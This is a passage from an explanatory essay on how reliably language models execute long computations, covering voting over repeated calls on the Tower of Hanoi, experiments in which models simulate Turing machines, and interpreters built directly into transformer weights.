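| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A lead of 4 would be enough for 30 discs, which take over a billion moves. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

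With a lead of 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took more than three million calls. An ordinary program of a few lines does the same task almost instantly.

Voting works only if the calls don't keep making the same mistake. In a test on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never went wrong on the same step. But in the full run, the calls got a few steps wrong much more often than the rest, for no apparent reason. The most extreme case was step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The third peg held discs 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. Some calls read the list from the wrong end, took 14 for the top disc, and moved disc 13 onto it. The program also threw away any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were often wrong. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong.

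This is the arrangement in the second version of Turing's argument, where a clerk does one step at a sitting and leaves a note for the next. The model's parameters and the rule in the prompt stay the same. The position is the tape, and the previous move supplies the state, which is only whether the smallest disc has just moved. The prompt for step 1,000,000 is no longer than the prompt for step 1, because the note contains everything that changes. Dividing the work this way is not enough by itself. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also restarted their model from the current position, but they asked for several moves at once, left the model to find the method and took no votes.

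People supplied the method and divided the problem into steps, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish having an idea for a solution ("insight") from carrying it out ("execution"), and they tested only execution on this puzzle. The surrounding program also helped a little by rejecting any position that did not contain each disc from 1 to 20 exactly once. A smaller experiment used calls to the model to decide how to break a multiplication into parts, with other calls used to vote on the proposals. That system was always right on five-digit numbers and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones. Breaking sums into small operations had also helped the models in Qiao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

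### Asking a model to run a Turing machine

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved with one fixed method, but a universal machine has to follow any table it is given. In 2024, a post on Twitter reported that Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, could act as a Turing machine. Given only examples of tapes, it worked out the rules and continued new tapes correctly. This was an early demonstration of inferring a rule from examples and applying it, which is more than following a written rule, but it provides little evidence about long runs.

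Later tests measured them. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to run tag systems step by step. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026), Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler asked them to run Turing machines. They generated 116 random machines with 2, 4 or 8 states, all of which halt after 8 to 128 steps. The state was written on the tape just before the scanned symbol, as in Turing's universal machine. The prompt described how to carry out any step in seven small operations, such as finding the state, looking up the matching rule and replacing one piece of text with another. A program checked the tape after every step and stopped the run at the first mistake.

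The four models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The share of runs without errors dropped sharply after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct after 60 steps. Lima and colleagues describe this as predicting a correct step about 25% of the time, which is misleading because one early mistake counts against every later step. If errors were independent and a quarter of runs were correct after 60 steps, the model would get about 97.7% of single steps right. At that rate it would finish a 128-step run without errors about 5% of the time. Voting with a lead of 3 would raise that to 99.8% by Meyerson and colleagues' formula, but Lima and colleagues did not try voting, and a model might well repeat its mistakes on a confusing table.

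Lima and colleagues ran every machine in two ways. In one, the model saw the whole conversation so far, and in the other it saw only the instructions, the table and the present tape. Meyerson and colleagues used the second method, and *LEAD* (2026) describes it, with one isolated call per step, as a way to stop errors building up in the text. In this test, however, the models did better with the full history, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 with full history completed any runs of 128 steps. Lima and colleagues suspect that the earlier worked steps serve as examples for the next one. The rules can be followed without these examples, but they may help a model that doesn't follow the rules quite reliably. Including the full history raised the cost of Gemini's runs from $71 to $199.

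*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found a similar decline in arithmetic procedures, with average accuracy across the models about 43 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5. Models hardly ever corrected a wrong answer later in the same response. Stronger models than the four Lima and colleagues tested exist as of late 2026, so the exact limits in their experiment will already be out of date.

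### Programs built into the weights

A transformer's parameters can also be set without training. In March 2026, Percepta's *Field Notes* announced a computer inside a transformer that runs C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) starts from the premise that language models can solve research-level math problems but struggle with long, simple computations unless they use outside tools.

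According to *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, an outside check on austegard.com, Percepta wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, directly into a transformer's parameters, without training the model to do this. The transformer runs a program by writing tokens, and looks up stored values in its own earlier text.

The lookup has to be exact and fast. Percepta restricted each attention head to vectors of two numbers and placed the memory addresses on a parabola. For example, we can give address a the point (2a, −a²) and search for address b with the vector (b, 1). The score is 2ab − a², which is highest when a = b. A search for address 5 gives 24 for address 4, 25 for address 5 and 24 for address 6. Ordinary attention scores every earlier token. But the points on a parabola are corners of one convex shape, and a computer can find the corner furthest in a given direction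 by repeatedly halving the range. With a million stored values, that takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) puts exact circuits into an already trained language model. They add less than 0.06% to the arithmetic the model does, and after a calculation the model nearly always carries on with its sentence. Calling a Python program is easier and adds nothing to the model, so the circuits are meant for settings that don't allow the model to run outside code.
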